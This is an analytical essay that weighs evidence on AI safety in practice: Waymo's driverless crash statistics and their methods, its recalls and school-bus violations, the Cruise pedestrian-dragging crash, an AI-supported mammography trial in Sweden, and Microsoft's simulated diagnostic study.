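By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
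|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Any airbag inflated | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

Waymo doesn't publish the totals for the first three rows, but they can be calculated from the differences and percentages it does publish. The counts include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, which is investigating the crash.

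Waymo estimates how often human drivers would have crashed from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to include them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

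Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and do three-quarters of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is three. If a taxi company does three-quarters of its driving in the centre, the fair comparison is with the five crashes per million miles that human drivers would have with that same mix.

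A subtler choice is whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's mileage covers only its own cars, so the right human rate to compare it with is crashed vehicles per mile. Counting crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are, because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

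The comparison between Waymo and human drivers is still imperfect. Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data do not show it, and none of its cities gets much snow. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. A comparison of insurance claims that Waymo cites addresses the age of the cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of cars built between 2018 and 2021.

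Waymo's researchers have published their method in a scientific journal. Their first comparison, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for humans, though Waymo's rate was based on only about three crashes. A second paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. It found 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 85% fewer serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments*. The advantage has therefore held up as the mileage has grown.

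The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. For IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers reviewed the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

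The two sets of results differ more within individual cities. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Both could be right, because the IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property and covers an earlier period. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

### Deaths and freeways

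Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. A fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. Waymo's total is still below that, and it includes miles driven by many versions of its software.

The comparison leaves out freeways too, because Waymo has driven few miles on them. In November 2026 the company recalled 4,488 cars after 11 cases of its cars entering closed freeway lanes. Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that Waymo had no final repair and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. A competent driver easily handles a change in conditions such as a closed lane, but 271 million miles on ordinary streets were no evidence that the cars could.

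### Shares of crashes and crashes per mile

Cummings's analysis of self-driving crashes in California in 2023 is much less favourable. She links 50% of them to possible false detections, in which a car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there and the vehicle behind runs into it. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other people. Failures to detect hazards such as poles and flooded roads account for 10%. The remaining 7% involved planning mistakes, in which a car senses its surroundings correctly but chooses a bad course.

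Cummings is alarmed by the 50% because human-driven cars are struck from behind in only about 30% of their crashes. The share for automated cars used to be even higher. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates*, put it at 73% of crashes that happened while the cars were driving themselves.

A type of crash can make up a larger share of the total even as it becomes less common. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had 169 rear-end injury crashes, about 17% of their total, while Waymo had 88, or 48% of its total. The share was higher for Waymo because it avoided most other kinds of injury crash. At junctions, for example, it had 15 where human drivers would have had 404.

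Cummings may still be right about unnecessary braking. Waymo improves least on human drivers in rear-end crashes, as one would expect if its cars sometimes brake for nothing. But neither set of figures can show whether the braking was unnecessary, since a car that stops for a real pedestrian can also be hit from behind by an inattentive driver. Cummings's categories also cover other companies, and IIHS could not calculate crash rates for those because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

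According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only the two smaller categories, missed detections and planning mistakes. A low crash rate is consistent with this. It means that the failures nobody foresaw have been rare or mild enough for the cars to do better than people overall.

Cummings and Waymo disagree about who is driving. Cummings argues that no company operates a true self-driving car, because remote staff interpret difficult scenes for the cars or even steer them, and that any claim that AI drives better than people is therefore false. Waymo replies that its staff only provide information at a car's request, and that an outside audit found that this arrangement follows industry best practice. The crash record measures how the cars and staff perform together. A city deciding whether to allow the taxis can use that record as it stands, because the service includes the staff. The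 record is much weaker evidence about how a network performs alone, and Cummings worries about weapons that move too fast for anyone to help.

Opacity may have delayed a fix for false detections. Cummings reports that nobody knows what causes them, though there is some evidence that shadows do, and low sun may contribute. But she also complains that the companies do not share what they learn from accidents. Some of the ignorance may therefore come from secrecy rather than opacity, and a company's own engineers may know more than she does.

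### A pedestrian under a car

Cummings's main example of an unexpected action is a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing a street at night and knocked her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise. The Cruise car detected her and braked hard but still hit her, and she fell underneath. It then moved to the kerb, dragging her for about 20 feet. She spent almost a year in hospital.

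The car had no sensors underneath, but its accelerometers had registered a collision just after its camera detected the woman. Few people would keep driving after hitting someone who then disappeared from view. Cummings adds that the software had predicted a collision at least seven seconds in advance, yet the car sped up and did not sound its horn.

This failure fully counts as brittleness, because a competent driver would have coped with the second half of the accident. Opacity was less of an obstacle, because investigators could reconstruct what the car had sensed and predicted. Engineers can prevent a repeat with a simple rule that a car must stay still after hitting a person until somebody has checked. Thinking of such a rule before the accident is harder. Crash rates do not help with that, because they would include one serious injury whether or not the car had dragged her.

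### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past such buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and a software release in August changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car set off again.

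The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, while investigating a rise in such events, and by 17 November all 3,067 affected cars had new software. On this account, opacity hardly slowed the repair, since the engineers needed about a month and could describe the fault in a sentence.

However, The Independent reported that by January Austin's school district had counted 24 alleged violations, some of them after the update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened afterwards (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the update helped. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software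 Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

The company's explanation may also be incomplete. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, points out that many of the cars on video never visibly stopped or slowed down, so they cannot have stopped properly and then set off too early. He speculates that Waymo has moved towards end-to-end learning, in which a single network handles everything from sensors to steering. He had predicted that this would improve ordinary driving but make unusual cases hard to correct. If he is right, opacity would be a large part of the problem. He also counts the November update and the December recall as two failed repairs before January, although the recall report describes the update as the recall's remedy.

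One of the later violations had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes the case. The software's uncertainty led to the query, but the worker gave the wrong answer, and understanding the network better would not have corrected it.

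Koopman compares Waymo's violation rate with that of Austin's human drivers. Waymo's 24 violations came from a fleet of 200 cars, a rate of 12%, whereas he puts the human rate at about 1%. This exaggerates the gap, because taxis drive much more than private cars. NHTSA put Waymo's total at about two million miles a week in late 2025, or roughly 650 per car, which is perhaps two and a half times as far as a typical private car drives. After adjusting for mileage, Waymo's rate would still be four or five times the human rate. About 98% of the human drivers who got a ticket did not get a second one that term, whereas a software fault stays in every car until engineers remove it.

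None of the violations covered by the recall report caused a collision, so Waymo's crash rates do not include them. The 24 passes without an injury also do not show that passing a bus is safe, because, by the same reasoning as for mileage, they rule out only an injury risk above about one in eight per pass.

When a television station asked about the violations, Waymo said in part that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. Koopman rejects the average as an answer. He wants a driverless car to be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver in *each* situation, and to stay out of situations where it is not. The average is the right measure of whether the taxis reduce injuries overall, but it does little to justify operating them with a known fault. Waymo took its cars off freeways until it could repair the fault, but refused the Austin school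 district's request to stop driving during school bus hours.

### Mammograms with radiologists in charge

The strongest evidence from medicine comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (The Lancet, January 2026). In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of these images, and two read those with the highest scores. Radiologists decided which women to call back.

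Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group (338 of 420) and 73.8% in the other group (262 of 355). The remaining cancers, 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between one screening and the next. The AI group had no more false alarms than the other.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. This 12% drop was not statistically significant, since chance could easily produce a difference of 11 between counts of this size. Some of the extra cancers would probably have turned up at the next screening, so finding them early may help, but others might never have caused harm. The trial is good evidence that radiologists using this system find more cancers, but much weaker evidence that they miss fewer dangerous ones.

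Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, ecancer reported in January 2026. Only one radiologist reads a scan that the system scores as low risk, so if the system fails on an unusual kind of tumour, that radiologist has to catch the mistake alone. If a fault affected one woman in 10,000, that would be about five women in the AI group, too few to notice in the averages.

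The researchers could measure the system's benefit in the trial without understanding how it scored an image. The radiologists could also check its marks against the image. But the trial compared two ways of screening, so it cannot show how long engineers would take to trace a fault. A hospital with different machines or a later version of the software would need new evidence.

### Simulated patients

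In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft describes a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, published in Science in October 2026. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system got 83% right and the physicians, who could use reference materials, got 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system got 80% and the physicians got 47%.

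This is a harder test than a multiple-choice exam because the system has to decide what to find out, but it is still far from a clinical trial. In the version that Microsoft described in 2025, a language model answered questions from the case notes and made up plausible results for tests that the original doctors had not ordered. The system never had to deal with a patient who was confused, frightened or getting worse. The physicians also worked without the specialists they would normally consult on such hard cases, so their 36% is not an estimate of how often hospitals get them right.

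The physicians did better on the typical cases than on the very hard ones, as expected, but the system did slightly worse on the typical cases. Perhaps the things that make a case hard for a doctor, such as a disease that few doctors have ever seen, have little effect on the performance of a model trained on text about them. The journal's cases may also be more similar to the text that the underlying models learned from. Either way, a hospital cannot assume that a system that solves the hardest cases will do well with ordinary patients.

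The averages also do not show how serious the errors were. The system was wrong in one in five typical emergency cases, and an error could mean confusing two mild infections or missing a heart attack. Because every puzzle had a diagnosis to find, the results do not show how often the system would report disease in a healthy person. In laboratory tests, some leading models reported disease even when they received no scan.

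A doctor can inspect the questions MAI-DxO asks and the tests it orders. If it never ordered an ECG for a patient with chest pain, the doctor could see the omission without knowing what happened inside the model. That could make some faults easier to find than in a network that only outputs a score. But MAI-DxO was tested in a simulation with no patients and no repairs, which is not evidence of how well it would work on a ward.
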